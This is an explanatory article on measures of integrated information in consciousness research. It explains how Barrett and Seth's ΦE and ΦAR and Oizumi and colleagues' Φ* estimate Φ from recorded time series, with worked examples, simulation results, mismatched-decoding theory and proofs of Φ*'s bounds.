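# Phi-star (Φ*) and the Barrett–Seth measures: estimating integrated information in discrete and continuous systems

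## What is integrated information, and who proposed phi-star?

Integrated information, or Φ, is the information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. It is the central quantity of integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first published in 2004. Researchers have proposed several formulas for measuring Φ, and most of the practical ones are based on a formula that requires more knowledge of a system than anyone has of a brain. Phi-star, or Φ*, is a formula for use on recorded activity. Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2016) introduced and named it in *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective*. Readers sometimes credit it to Adam Barrett and Anil Seth instead, probably because they had already proposed two measures for the same purpose, ΦE and ΦAR, in *Practical Measures of Integrated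 Information for Time-Series Data* (2011).

According to IIT, consciousness is identical to integrated information. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains that, under IIT, a system of the right kind has consciousness in the way a particle has mass, so calling consciousness a product of the system would be too weak.

Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, motivated integrated information by comparing a person with two devices, a photodiode and a camera chip. A photodiode facing a screen can distinguish light from dark, as a person can. But the photodiode has only two possible states, so entering one of them yields 1 bit of information, while a person who sees darkness rules out every other scene they might have seen. A camera chip with a million binary photodiodes has 2^1,000,000 possible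 states, but the photodiodes never affect one another, so cutting the chip into a million pieces would leave its performance unchanged. A person's experience can't be divided into independent parts like this. On this view, consciousness requires a large number of possible states that belong to the system as a whole.

Balduzzi and Tononi pointed out that neither the number of neurons nor their activity tracks consciousness. The cerebellum has more neurons than the thalamocortical system (the cortex and the closely connected thalamus), but consciousness depends on the thalamocortical system. Neurons there are about as active in early sleep, when consciousness fades, as in quiet wakefulness, and they fire even more strongly during a generalized seizure. IIT predicts that Φ does track consciousness and that it falls under deep anaesthesia or in dreamless sleep, which researchers could test if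 they could compute Φ from recordings. The theory is controversial. In *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016), the physicist Tegmark considered it fairly uncontroversial that consciousness requires integration, but called the further claim that integration is enough for consciousness a bold one.

### Four quantities from information theory

Entropy is the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone sees it:

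H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes x, and p(x) is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about X for someone who knows Y:

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x,y) log₂ p(x|y)

Suppose a friend reports the result of a fair coin flip but gets it wrong one time in ten. After the report, the odds are nine to one that the coin landed as reported, and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain.

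Mutual information is the difference between the two, the uncertainty that Y removes:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The mutual information between the coin and the friend's report is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Mutual information is never negative, and it is symmetric, so the coin carries as much information about the report as the report does about the coin. In work on Φ, X is usually the past state of a system and Y its present state, so the present state corresponds to the friend's report.

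The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution, p, departs from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

With the bent coin as p and a fair coin as q, the divergence is 0.53 bits. Reversing the roles gives 0.74 bits, so divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The 0.53 matches the earlier figure because the friend's report moves the odds from even to nine to one, and the new odds diverge from the old by 0.53 bits whichever face the friend names. Mutual information is always an average of such divergences, and the definition of Φ relies on this.

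For a continuous quantity such as a voltage, integrals replace the sums. Entropy then loses some of its meaning. For instance, its value changes when the units change from volts to millivolts. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) explain in *Measuring Integrated Information* that mutual information keeps its meaning because the problematic terms in the separate entropies cancel. Different units of information can also complicate comparisons between papers. Barrett and Seth use natural logarithms, which give information in nats, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

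### The 2008 Φ

Balduzzi and Tononi's measure is the model for ΦE, ΦAR and Φ*. It applies to systems of discrete elements, each typically either silent (0) or firing (1). These systems change in time steps, and their next state depends only on the present one, so they are Markovian. The measure quantifies how much the present state narrows down the state one step earlier.

The calculation starts by assigning the same probability to every possible past state, which gives the maximum-entropy distribution. Balduzzi and Tononi interpreted this as an intervention, in which the investigator puts the system into each possible state in turn and observes what follows. Bayes' rule then converts the probabilities of the present state given each past state into a posterior distribution over past states given the present one. The effective information is the divergence of this posterior from the uniform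 distribution.

One of their examples is a system of three AND-gates, each of which fires only if the other two have just fired. The state 001 can only follow 110, one of eight possible past states, so its effective information is 3 bits. The state 000 can follow any of four states, so its effective information is 1 bit. If all eight past states are equally likely, 000 occurs half the time and each of the other four reachable states occurs one time in eight. The average effective information is therefore 2 bits, which is the mutual information between past and present.

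The calculation measures integration by dividing the system X into two parts, A and B. Each part has its own uniform distribution over past states and its own posterior, with input from the other part treated as random noise. The product of the two posteriors describes what the parts separately reveal about the past. The integrated information of a given present state is the divergence of the whole system's posterior from that product.

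The last step is to average over present states. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the product splits into one term for each part, and the average comes out as

Φ = H(A₀|A₁) + H(B₀|B₁) − H(X₀|X₁)

where 0 marks the past and 1 the present. In words, Φ is the extra uncertainty about the past that results from cutting the system. With a uniform past, the entropy of the whole is exactly the sum of the entropies of the parts, H(X₀) = H(A₀) + H(B₀), and the same quantity therefore also equals

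Φ = I(X₀;X₁) − I(A₀;A₁) − I(B₀;B₁)

Φ is the information of the whole system minus the information of each of its parts. It cannot be negative because it is an average of divergences, and it cannot exceed the information of the whole because the subtracted terms cannot be negative.

Suppose a system has two elements, A and B, and each copies the other's last output. The present state of the whole system determines its past state completely, which gives 2 bits of information. Each element's present state gives 0 bits about its own past, because it copies only the other element, so Φ is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. In a second system, each element copies its own last output, so the elements are independent, like those of the camera chip. The whole still gives 2 bits, but each element now gives 1 bit about its own past, so Φ is 2 − 2 = 0.

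The value of Φ depends on where the system is cut. Balduzzi and Tononi considered two unconnected copying pairs, which together generate 4 bits. A cut between the pairs correctly gives a Φ of 0, while a cut through both pairs gives 4 bits. They therefore evaluated Φ at the minimum information partition, the cut across which the least information is integrated after correcting for the sizes of the parts.

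### Why the 2008 Φ does not work on recordings

The uniform past is what makes the mathematics tidy, and it is also the source of the trouble.

Many quantities that neuroscientists record, such as voltages, vary continuously. No uniform distribution exists over the whole number line, because a constant density over an infinite range cannot add up to a probability of one. Extra constraints do give a distribution with the greatest entropy. For a given mean and variance, it is the bell-shaped Gaussian. But there is no principled way to choose the constraints, and different constraints give different values of Φ. Barrett and Seth allowed an exception for variables with a closed and bounded range. This is of little help with brains because, as Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) observe in *Integrated information theory*, neither the membrane potential of a neuron nor the field potential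 around it has precise hard limits. The current version of the theory, IIT 4.0, still assumes a uniform distribution, so the difficulty remains.

The other obstacle applies even when the states are discrete. A uniform past gives weight to every possible state, so the investigator needs the full transition table, which gives the probability of moving from each state to every possible next state. A system of n binary elements has 2ⁿ states. Forty neurons have about a trillion, and recording each of them once at one sample per millisecond would take some 35 years, even if none repeated. Real systems also revisit a small fraction of their states and may never reach the rest. Experimenters could in principle force a network into the missing states by stimulating some neurons and silencing others, but Oizumi, Amari and colleagues judged this extremely demanding in *Measuring integrated information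 from the decoding perspective* (2015), the preprint of the Φ* article.

Barrett and Seth also raised a problem with systems whose next state depends on earlier states as well as the present one. An investigator could assign a uniform distribution to the entire history or only to the latest state, and there is no obvious way to choose between them.

A uniform past may also be the wrong assumption for a brain. Balduzzi and Tononi defended it on the grounds that no past state can be excluded in advance. Tegmark replied that brains never enter such maximum-entropy states, in which a typical neuron would fire about half the time, far more than in an epileptic seizure. His objection seems fair if the aim is to measure what a brain is doing, but weaker if the aim is to measure what it could do.

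### Who proposed which measure

Barrett and Seth's remedy, in January 2011, was to replace the uniform distribution over past states with the empirical distribution, which is how often the system actually visits each state. ΦE is the whole-minus-sum formula with this change, and ΦAR is a version that uses linear regression.

Once the substitution makes the past non-uniform, the entropies of the parts need not add up to the entropy of the whole. For example, two elements that always agree have an entropy of 1 bit each but only 1 bit together. The two formulas for the 2008 Φ are then no longer equal, so they define separate measures. The formula with mutual information gives ΦE, and the one with conditional entropies gives ΦH, or stochastic interaction, which Nihat Ay had already defined on other grounds. Barrett and Seth described both and preferred ΦE.

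Masafumi Oizumi, Shun-ichi Amari, Toru Yanagawa, Naotaka Fujii and Naotsugu Tsuchiya proposed Φ* four years later, in a preprint posted in May 2015 and an article published in January 2016. They adopted the empirical distribution from Barrett and Seth, but argued that ΦE and ΦH can take values that integrated information should not take, and offered Φ* as the replacement. Φ* measures the information lost when one infers the past as if the parts were independent.

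Barrett and Seth later worked on Φ*, which may have added to the confusion about who proposed it. With Pedro Mediano, they compared it with five other measures on simulated networks of eight elements and corrected its published formula for Gaussian data. In their paper, they credit the measure to Oizumi and colleagues.

The symbols differ from paper to paper:

| Quantity | Barrett and Seth | Oizumi and colleagues | Tegmark | Mediano and colleagues |
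|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2008 Φ (uniform past) | ΦDM | Φ | φ2.0 | Φ2008 |
| ΦE (whole minus sum, empirical past) | ΦE | ΦI | φB | Φ |
| ΦAR (regression version of ΦE) | ΦAR | – | – | – |
| ΦH (stochastic interaction) | Φ̃E | ΦH | φM | Φ̃ |
| Φ* (loss from mismatched decoding) | – | Φ* | φMD | Φ* |

Plain Φ is the symbol readers are most likely to misread, because different sources use it for different quantities. Oizumi and colleagues use it for the 2008 measure. Mediano and colleagues use it for ΦE, which, unlike the 2008 measure, can be negative. In IIT 4.0 it is a third quantity, a sum over many sets of parts that covers future states as well as past ones.

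## How did Barrett and Seth make integrated information measurable from time series?

Barrett and Seth defined ΦE by replacing the uniform distribution over past states in the 2008 Φ with the empirical distribution. Researchers can get this distribution directly from a recording, without intervening in the system.

The change affects how much a connection contributes to the measure. Suppose one neuron always copies the last output of another, which fires in one time step out of twenty. A uniform past treats firing and silence as equally likely, so the copy provides 1 bit about the original. With the empirical past, it provides only 0.29 bits on average, because the original is usually silent. ΦE therefore describes a system's actual behaviour, while the 2008 Φ is closer to a measure of its capacity.

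The calculation now needs only the joint distribution of the present state and the state τ steps earlier. For discrete states, an investigator can estimate this distribution by counting pairs of states, without Bayes' rule. The same definition covers continuous quantities and systems with a longer memory, which the investigator observes with whatever history they have.

The recording's statistics must be stationary, meaning constant over time, for the counts to be meaningful. The system must also be noisy. Barrett and Seth removed the uniform distribution over past states, which was the only source of probabilities in deterministic systems, so they leave ΦE undefined for those systems.

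### The definition of ΦE

For a system X cut into two parts, A and B, the quantity to calculate is

I(X₀;X₁) − I(A₀;A₁) − I(B₀;B₁)

As before, 0 marks the past and 1 the present, but they can now be any number of steps τ apart. The first term is the time-lagged mutual information of the whole system, which is how much information its present state gives about its state τ steps earlier. The second term is how much information A's present state gives about A's past when B is ignored. The third is the same for B. Subtracting the second and third terms from the first leaves the information about the past that is available only from the two parts together.

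ΦE is the value of this expression at the minimum information bipartition. Barrett and Seth considered only bipartitions to save computing time. A system of eight elements has 127 of them, and the investigator calculates the expression for each. Cutting off a single element nearly always loses little information because one element holds little, so Barrett and Seth divide each result by the entropy of the less uncertain part before looking for the smallest. They then report the undivided value for the bipartition they selected. This procedure makes ΦE unstable in some networks.

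Because ΦE averages over present states, it gives one value for a whole stationary stretch of activity.

The value depends on the lag, even when the system and its wiring stay the same. Suppose two elements copy each other's last output with some noise. At a lag of one step, each element's state carries information about the other's past and none about its own, so all the information is integrated. At a lag of two steps, each element's state has been copied to the other and back, so each carries information about its own past. The parts then account for all the information, and the expression is zero.

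### Why ΦE and ΦH are different measures

Stochastic interaction keeps the conditional entropies of the 2008 Φ:

ΦH = H(A₀|A₁) + H(B₀|B₁) − H(X₀|X₁)

To compare ΦH with ΦE, write each mutual information as an entropy minus a conditional entropy, as in I(X₀;X₁) = H(X₀) − H(X₀|X₁), and collect the terms. For any given cut,

ΦE = ΦH − [H(A₀) + H(B₀) − H(X₀)]

The bracket is the mutual information between A and B at a single moment, which is zero for a uniform past. In an empirical distribution, parts that influence each other or receive the same input usually correlate, so the bracket is positive and ΦH exceeds ΦE by exactly that amount. Mediano and colleagues give the same relation.

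Each formula preserves a different property of the original. ΦH is still an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the distribution of the whole's past given its present and the product of the corresponding distributions for the parts, so it cannot be negative. ΦE can be negative, but Barrett and Seth preferred it because it is literally the information of the whole minus the information of the parts.

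### The recipe for Gaussian data

Both formulas apply to any stationary noisy system, but estimating the joint distribution of many continuous variables takes more data than most experiments provide. The problem is much easier if the data are Gaussian, because means and covariances then determine the whole distribution, and information depends only on the covariances. Forty recording channels require 2,420 distinct numbers, whereas forty binary neurons have about a trillion possible states.

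The recipe has four steps.

1. Estimate the covariance matrix C, which holds the variance of each element and the covariance of each pair at the same moment.
2. Estimate the lagged covariance matrix L, which holds the covariance of each element's past with each element's present.
3. Calculate the partial covariance matrix, R = C − L C⁻¹ Lᵀ. It describes the spread that remains in the past state once the present state is known.
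4. Calculate the information of the whole, I(X₀;X₁) = ½ ln (det C / det R).

The determinant, det, reduces a covariance matrix to one number that measures the overall spread of the states. For a single element, it is the variance. It shrinks when elements correlate, because correlated elements fill less of the space of possible states. The formula therefore compares the spread of past states before and after one knows the present state. For part A, the investigator keeps only the rows and columns of C and L that belong to A and repeats steps 3 and 4.

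If the investigator already has a linear model of the system, the covariances follow from the model and no data are necessary. In the simplest linear autoregressive model, each state is a weighted sum of the previous state plus fresh noise:

X₁ = W X₀ + E

The matrix W holds the connection strengths, and N is the covariance matrix of the noise E. Taking the covariance of both sides gives

C = W C Wᵀ + N

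because the system is stationary and C is the same before and after the step. This is the discrete-time Lyapunov equation, which standard software solves for C. The lagged covariance is then L = C Wᵀ. For models that reach back several steps, Barrett and Seth stack the recent states into one long vector, which turns the model into a one-step model with more variables.

In a two-element example that can be worked out by hand, each element receives a quarter of its own last value, a quarter of the other's last value, and independent noise with a variance of 1. The Lyapunov equation gives each element a variance of 7/6 and the pair a covariance of 1/6. The elements are slightly correlated, despite their independent noise, because both receive the same input from the previous step. Every entry of L, the matrix of covariances between present and previous values, is 1/3.

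For the whole system, det C is 4/3 and det R is 1, so the information is ½ ln (4/3), or 0.144 nats. For each element alone, the variance of its past falls from 7/6 to 15/14 once its present is known, which gives ½ ln (49/45), or 0.043 nats. The sum for the two elements is ln (49/45), or 0.085 nats, so ΦE is 0.144 − 0.085 = 0.059 nats. The mutual information between the elements at any one moment is ½ ln (49/48), or 0.010 nats, and adding this to ΦE gives a ΦH of 0.069 nats.

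### ΦAR: the same recipe for data that are not Gaussian

Neural data are often not Gaussian. For their second measure, ΦAR, Barrett and Seth apply the Gaussian formula to such data and interpret the result as a comparison of predictions.

Linear regression finds the weighted sum of the present values that best predicts a past value. The covariance matrix of the prediction errors is exactly the partial covariance R from step 3, whatever the distribution of the data. The ratio det C / det R therefore measures how far regression on the present reduces the spread of the past. In the two-element system, an element's present explains about 8% of the variance in its own past. ΦAR measures how well the present of the whole predicts the past of the whole and subtracts the same measure for the parts, using the bipartition with the smallest result after the correction for size. The covariance matrices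 are enough to compute it, so there is no need to run the regressions. Since the ratio is the same in either direction of time, ΦAR can also be read as a comparison of predictions about the future.

For Gaussian data, ΦAR equals ΦE. The entropy of a Gaussian variable depends only on the determinant of its covariance matrix, so the entropy of the past given the present depends only on det R. Regression captures all the dependence between past and present, because Gaussian variables can only depend on one another linearly.

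In non-Gaussian data, the identity between R and the regression errors still holds, but the link between R and entropy does not. ΦAR is then a measure of linear prediction, and how close it comes to ΦE depends on the system. If one element followed the square of another whose values were symmetric around zero, their covariance would be zero, and the connection would add nothing to ΦAR, however much information it carried.

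### The simulations

Barrett and Seth tested the measures on networks of eight elements. Each network followed the one-step linear model, and each element received independent noise with a variance of 1. They calculated ΦE exactly from each network's connection matrix. They also simulated each network, estimated ΦE from the time series as if they did not know the model, and repeated this ten times.

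The first four networks in the table are simple designs. In the chain and the two rings, every connection has strength 0.25. In the uniform network, every element connects to all seven others with strength 1/14. An automatic search produced the last two networks. All values are in nats at a lag of one step, and the estimates are averages over simulations of 3,000 time points.

| Network | ΦE, exact | ΦE, estimated | ΦH, exact | ΦAR, estimated with exponential noise |
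|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0.0323 | 0.037 | 0.0323 | 0.038 (9 of 10 runs) |
| One-way ring | 0.0645 | 0.063 | 0.0645 | 0.061 |
| Two-way ring | 0.1283 | 0.122 | 0.1387 | 0.125 |
| Uniform network | 0.0795 | 0.072 | 0.0894 | 0.073 |
| Best with fixed strengths | 0.2502 | 0.244 | 0.2652 | 0.245 (9 of 10 runs) |
| Best with variable strengths | 0.2965 | 0.291 | 0.3012 | 0.287 (7 of 10 runs) |

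The exact values for the simple designs depend mainly on how many connections are cut. A single connection of strength 0.25 carries about 0.0323 nats in these networks. Cutting the chain in two severs one connection, cutting the one-way ring severs two, and cutting the two-way ring severs four. Four connections would give 0.129 nats, but the actual value for the two-way ring differs slightly because its elements are correlated.

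Each element receives the same total input, 0.5, in the uniform network as in the two-way ring, yet the uniform network has a lower ΦE. Cutting it in half severs 32 connections, but each carries only about 0.0026 nats, because the information in a weak connection grows roughly with the square of its strength. The low value also fits the idea behind Φ that a system whose elements all behave alike should integrate little information.

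Barrett and Seth added a few long-range shortcuts to the two-way ring, in the style of "small-world" networks. Unexpectedly, ΦE hardly changed, staying between 0.1266 and 0.1294 in three variants. This is probably because ΦE depends on the cut that loses the least information, and a shortcut inside one half does not increase that loss.

The method estimated integrated information well in the simulations. The exact values lay within about one standard deviation of the average estimates, and for six of the seven hand-designed networks the estimates varied between runs by less than 11% of their mean. For the seventh, a small-world ring, the estimates jumped between two values because two different cuts were nearly tied for the minimum. Three thousand points is a realistic amount of data, equal to three seconds of recording at one sample per millisecond. However, the conditions were favourable,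 because the data came from exactly the kind of model that the method assumes and the recording covered every element.

### Searching for networks with a high ΦE

Barrett and Seth used a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection, to find out which wiring gives the most integrated information. Each run began with 30 random networks and lasted 200 generations. In every generation, the program calculated ΦE for each network, favoured the highest scorers, and altered a couple of connections in their offspring. They did 20 runs under each of two sets of rules.

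Under the first set, every element had exactly two inputs of strength 0.25, as in the two-way ring. The best network reached 0.2502, about twice the ring's value, and 6 of the 20 runs found it. By the arithmetic above, this corresponds to about eight severed connections out of sixteen, so the search had found a wiring with no weak place to cut. Under the second set, an element could have any number of equal inputs totaling 0.5. The best network reached 0.2965, and only 2 of the 20 runs found it.

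Small changes to the wiring of the first network usually lowered ΦE by 10–20%. In the second, more than a fifth of such changes lowered it by half or more. This sensitivity could make ΦE hard to use on a brain, because nobody knows a brain's exact wiring. However, some of the larger drops may come from the choice of cut rather than from a real loss of integration.

Barrett and Seth observed that both winning networks were highly irregular, and took this to fit the idea that integrated information requires specialised elements as well as integration. But a high ΦE does not require irregular wiring, though it may help at some connection strengths. The one-way ring in their comparison had a total input of only 0.25 per element. With connections of 0.5, which the second set of rules allowed, the exact formula gives the ring a ΦE of ln (4/3), or 0.288 nats. This is within 3% of the best network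 the search found, even though every element in the ring has the same role. Mediano and colleagues later strengthened the connections of the ring and both winning networks until activity in all three died away at the same slow rate, and the ring then had a higher ΦE than either winning network.

### Other lags, and comparison with the 2008 Φ

ΦE can also show the time scale on which a system integrates information. Barrett and Seth tested two networks with one-step dynamics, the two-way ring and the best network with variable strengths. In both, ΦE was highest at a lag of one step and declined at longer lags. They then built a system that depended on its last three states, with a different connection matrix for each. Its ΦE was highest at a lag of two steps, as expected, because the matrix for that lag was a scaled-down copy of the network with the highest ΦE of all. This suggests calculating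 ΦE at several lags in a recording, where the right lag is unknown.

The 2008 Φ is not defined for continuous variables, so Barrett and Seth compared ΦE with a substitute in which the elements' past states were independent and Gaussian, each with the variance it has in the running system. For eight of their nine networks, the substitute came within about 11% of ΦE. For the ninth, the best network with fixed strengths, it gave 0.1254, half of ΦE, because it selected a different cut. The agreement is reassuring about the switch to the empirical distribution of past states, but only for systems whose elements are nearly independent at any one moment, as the substitute also assumes.

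### What the exponential-noise test can show

The last column of the table shows ΦAR for non-Gaussian data. Barrett and Seth replaced the Gaussian noise with exponentially distributed noise, keeping the variance at 1. Exponential noise is never negative and has a long tail of high values, a shape often seen in the pooled activity of spiking neurons. ΦAR was close to the Gaussian values, except in a few runs where the calculation selected a different cut. They took this as support for using ΦAR when ΦE isn't feasible to calculate.

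ΦAR depends only on covariances, and in a linear model the Lyapunov equation determines these from the connection strengths and the covariance of the noise. The test changed neither, so the true value of ΦAR had to stay the same. The test does show that 3,000 points are enough to estimate the covariances even when the noise is strongly skewed.

Barrett and Seth did not calculate ΦE under exponential noise, so they did not establish whether ΦAR is close to it for such data. There is some reason to expect the two to differ. In the one-way ring, an element's value is a quarter of its neighbour's last value plus noise that cannot be negative, so a low value rules out a high past value in the neighbour. A linear regression cannot use this information about the past.

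### Independent noise

The noise in all these simulations was independent across elements, which matters most when comparing ΦE and ΦH. In the table they never differ by more than 0.015 nats, and Barrett and Seth concluded that they behave in much the same way. But for a given cut, the difference between them is the information the parts share at a single moment, which was bound to be small with independent noise and weak connections.

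In a model of two recorded brain regions, the noise is likely to be correlated, because both regions may receive input from a third that nobody is recording. Mediano and colleagues examined the effect of this correlation in a two-element system like the one worked out above, but with connections of 0.4 instead of 0.25. As they increased the correlation, ΦH rose without limit and ΦE fell.

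## What was wrong with those measures, and how does phi-star repair them?

Correlated noise pushes ΦE and ΦH in opposite directions, and it can push both of them outside the range that integrated information should have. Oizumi and colleagues derived that range from the original idea of Φ, as the information a whole generates beyond its parts. It has two bounds:

- Integrated information must not be negative, because the parts on their own should never generate more information than the whole.
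- It must not exceed the information of the whole, I(X₀;X₁), because the parts cannot generate less than zero.

The 2008 Φ stays within both bounds. When the empirical distribution replaces the uniform one, ΦH can exceed the upper bound and ΦE can fall below the lower one.

### How ΦH and ΦE fail

ΦH exceeds ΦE by the mutual information between the parts at a single moment. If the present state of a system carries no information about its past, every term of ΦE is zero, and only this shared information remains:

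ΦH = H(A₀) + H(B₀) − H(X₀)

This is positive whenever the parts correlate. For example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin at every time step and sets both elements to the result. Each element has an entropy of 1 bit, as does the pair, so ΦH is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, even though the system retains nothing from one step to the next.

ΦE fails when the parts duplicate each other. If A and B are always in the same state, the present state of the whole gives exactly as much information about the past as the present state of either part. Call this amount I. ΦE subtracts it twice:

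ΦE = I − I − I = −I

Suppose a system stores the same bit in two elements. At each step, the bit flips with probability 0.1, and both elements change together. Zero and one are equally common in the long run, so the present state is like the friend's report of a coin flip when the friend is wrong one time in ten. It gives 0.531 bits of information about the past state and leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. Either element alone gives the same 0.531 bits, so ΦE is 0.531 − 2 × 0.531 = −0.531 bits.

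ΦH for the same system is 0.469 + 0.469 − 0.469 = 0.469 bits, which is within the bounds. (Oizumi and colleagues print this formula with the signs reversed, which would make ΦH negative.) But if the bit flips with a probability of 0.2, the information of the whole falls to 0.278 bits, while ΦH rises to 0.722 bits. At a probability of 0.5, the bit is in effect a fresh coin toss, so the information of the whole is zero, yet ΦH reaches its maximum of 1 bit.

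Correlations milder than perfect duplication can cause the same problem. Oizumi and colleagues found negative values of ΦE in a two-unit linear model with moderately correlated noise, and violations of both bounds in recordings from a monkey's cortex. Barrett and Seth's simulations, which used independent noise, did not show the problem.

### Decoding with the wrong model

ΦE goes wrong because it subtracts the parts' shared information once for each part. Oizumi and colleagues kept the first term, the information of the whole, and replaced the terms for the parts with a single quantity, I*. I* is the information about the past that one can still extract from the present while treating the parts as independent. The idea comes from communication theory.

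Suppose a sender transmits strings of zeros and ones through a noisy channel that flips each digit with a probability of 0.1. If every possible string were a valid message, each flip would turn one valid message into another, and the receiver would never notice. They therefore agree on a codebook, a limited set of strings that differ from one another in many places. Claude Shannon proved that, for long strings of N digits, a codebook can hold at most about 2^(N × I) strings if the receiver is to identify them almost without error. I is the mutual information between a transmitted digit and the received one, which is 0.531 bits here, so a codebook of 1,000-digit strings can hold about 2^531 of the 2^1,000 possibilities.

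To reach this limit, the receiver has to know how the noise behaves. For each string in the codebook, they multiply the probabilities p(y|x) of receiving each digit y if the sender transmitted x, then choose the string with the highest product. In mismatched decoding, the receiver does the same with the wrong probabilities, q(y|x). Merhav, Kaplan and colleagues (1994), in *On Information Rates for Mismatched Decoders*, give the example of a common decoder chip designed for one kind of noise that also has to work under fading or jamming.

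A receiver can have a wrong model of the channel and lose no information. If the channel flips one digit in ten but the receiver believes it flips one in five, they still choose the string that differs from the received one in the fewest places, just as they would with the right model. If they believe it flips nine in ten, they choose the string that differs in the most places and get no usable information. Most wrong models fall between these extremes, and I* is the information per digit that the receiver can still get.

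Information theorists call I* the generalized mutual information, and Merhav and colleagues adopted it from earlier work. It applies to codebooks whose digits come from independent random draws. Other kinds of codebook can do better than these only when the decoder uses the wrong probabilities. *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Mismatched Decoding* (Scarlett, Guillén i Fàbregas and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-symbol channel in which the best rate rises from 0.585 to 0.599 bits if all the strings contain the same number of each symbol. A mismatched decoder can therefore sometimes extract more than I*, and a loss calculated from I* may be somewhat too high. Independent draws still seem a reasonable model for a brain, since nobody selects its past states to make them easy to decode.

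Neuroscientists adopted mismatched decoding to find out whether correlations between neurons matter. In their version, the stimulus is the transmitted message, the response of a group of neurons is the received message, and the decoder treats the neurons as independent. If this decoder loses little information about the stimulus, the brain could ignore the correlations. Oizumi, Okada and Amari studied this question in *Information loss associated with imperfect observation and mismatched decoding* before Φ* was proposed.

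Nirenberg and colleagues proposed the first measure of the loss in 2001. Schneidman and colleagues soon noticed that the measured loss could exceed all the information in the responses, a fault that Eyherabide and Samengo (2018) describe in *Assessing the Relevance of Specific Response Features in the Neural Code*. In 2005 Latham and Nirenberg solved the problem by adding an adjustable exponent, which appears as β in the formula for I*.

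IIT calls information about a stimulus extrinsic, because an outside observer uses it to learn about something outside the system. The theory concerns intrinsic information, which depends only on the system's own states. Oizumi and colleagues therefore replaced the stimulus with the system's past state and the response with its present state. The decoder is only a way to calculate Φ*, and nothing in the brain has to do any decoding.

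### The definition of Φ*

For a system in two parts, the decoder uses the product

q(x₁|x₀) = p(a₁|a₀) p(b₁|b₀)

where a and b are the states of A and B when the whole system is in state x. Each factor is the true probability of a part's present state given that part's own past. The product would be correct if neither part influenced the other and no common noise affected them both. A system with more parts has one factor for each.

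I* is the highest value, over all β from zero upwards, of

I*(β) = −Σ p(x₁) log₂ [Σ p(x₀) q(x₁|x₀)^β] + Σ p(x₀,x₁) log₂ q(x₁|x₀)^β

The sum in square brackets runs over past states, the sum in front of it over present states, and the last sum over pairs of past and present states. Every p comes from the system's real activity, including any correlation between the parts in the past. Φ* is the information of the whole minus I*:

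Φ* = I(X₀;X₁) − I*

The formula for I* is easier to understand in another form. By Bayes' rule, a decoder with the model q^β assigns the past state x₀, given the present state x₁, the probability

r(x₀|x₁) = p(x₀) q(x₁|x₀)^β / Σ p(x₀′) q(x₁|x₀′)^β

where the sum runs over all past states x₀′. Substituting this into the formula gives

I*(β) = Σ p(x₀,x₁) log₂ [r(x₀|x₁) / p(x₀)]

I*(β) is therefore the average gain in the probability of the past state that occurred. The gain is 1 bit if decoding doubles that probability and negative if decoding lowers it.

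### What the exponent does

The duplicated bit shows why the exponent is necessary. The two elements always agree, but the decoder treats them as independent evidence. Each gives odds of nine to one for "no flip", so with β = 1 the decoder multiplies the odds and gets 81 to one. "No flip" is a reasonable conclusion, but those odds are far too high. An exponent of ½ takes their square root, which returns them to nine to one.

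In this example, q is 0.9² = 0.81 if the bit stayed the same and 0.1² = 0.01 if it flipped, so the formula becomes

I*(β) = −log₂ [½ (0.81^β + 0.01^β)] − 0.938β

| β | Decoder's odds that the bit did not flip | I*(β) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| ½ | 9 to 1 | 0.531 |
| 1 | 81 to 1 | 0.348 |
| 2 | 6,561 to 1 | −0.268 |

The highest value is 0.531 bits, at β = ½. This is all the information the system has, so Φ* is 0.531 − 0.531 = 0.

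It is legitimate to choose the β that gives the best result, because this exponent changes only the decoder's confidence. In the communication setting, raising all the products to the same positive power does not change which is largest, so the decoder chooses the same string for every β. Scarlett and colleagues explain that every β therefore gives a rate that the same decoder can achieve, and the highest of these rates is the most informative.

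Fixing β at 1 would give the loss that Nirenberg and colleagues first proposed. For the duplicated bit, that loss would be 0.531 − 0.348 = 0.183 bits, even though ignoring the duplication loses no information. If the system stored the same bit in four elements, each a separate part, the decoder's odds would be 6,561 to one and the loss would be 0.80 bits, more than the 0.531 bits available. Schneidman and colleagues had noticed this fault.

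Finding the best exponent is easy because I*(β) has a single peak. The function is concave, as Mediano and colleagues state, although Oizumi and colleagues call it convex.

### Proofs of three properties

The first property is that Φ* lies between zero and the information of the whole. To prove the lower bound, write the mutual information in the same form as I*(β):

I(X₀;X₁) = Σ p(x₀,x₁) log₂ [p(x₀|x₁) / p(x₀)]

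Subtracting I*(β) cancels p(x₀) and leaves

I(X₀;X₁) − I*(β) = Σ p(x₀,x₁) log₂ [p(x₀|x₁) / r(x₀|x₁)]

The mutual information minus I*(β) equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true probabilities of the past from the decoder's probabilities, averaged over present states. A divergence is never negative, so I*(β) cannot exceed the mutual information for any β, and Φ* cannot be negative.

The upper bound follows from the case β = 0. Every q^β is then 1, so the decoder does not use the present state and r(x₀|x₁) is just p(x₀). The gain is log₂ 1 = 0 for every pair of states, so I*(0) = 0. Since I* is the maximum over all β, it is at least zero, and Φ* therefore cannot exceed I(X₀;X₁). In the coin-toss system where ΦH fails, the information of the whole is zero, so both bounds are zero and so is Φ*.

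Eyherabide and Samengo point out that Latham and Nirenberg's proof of the corresponding bound ignored a few special cases, including some in which the decoder gives zero probability to an event that does occur. The bound still holds. Such an event cannot arise for Φ*, because whenever the whole system makes a transition, each part makes its corresponding transition, so every factor of q is positive.

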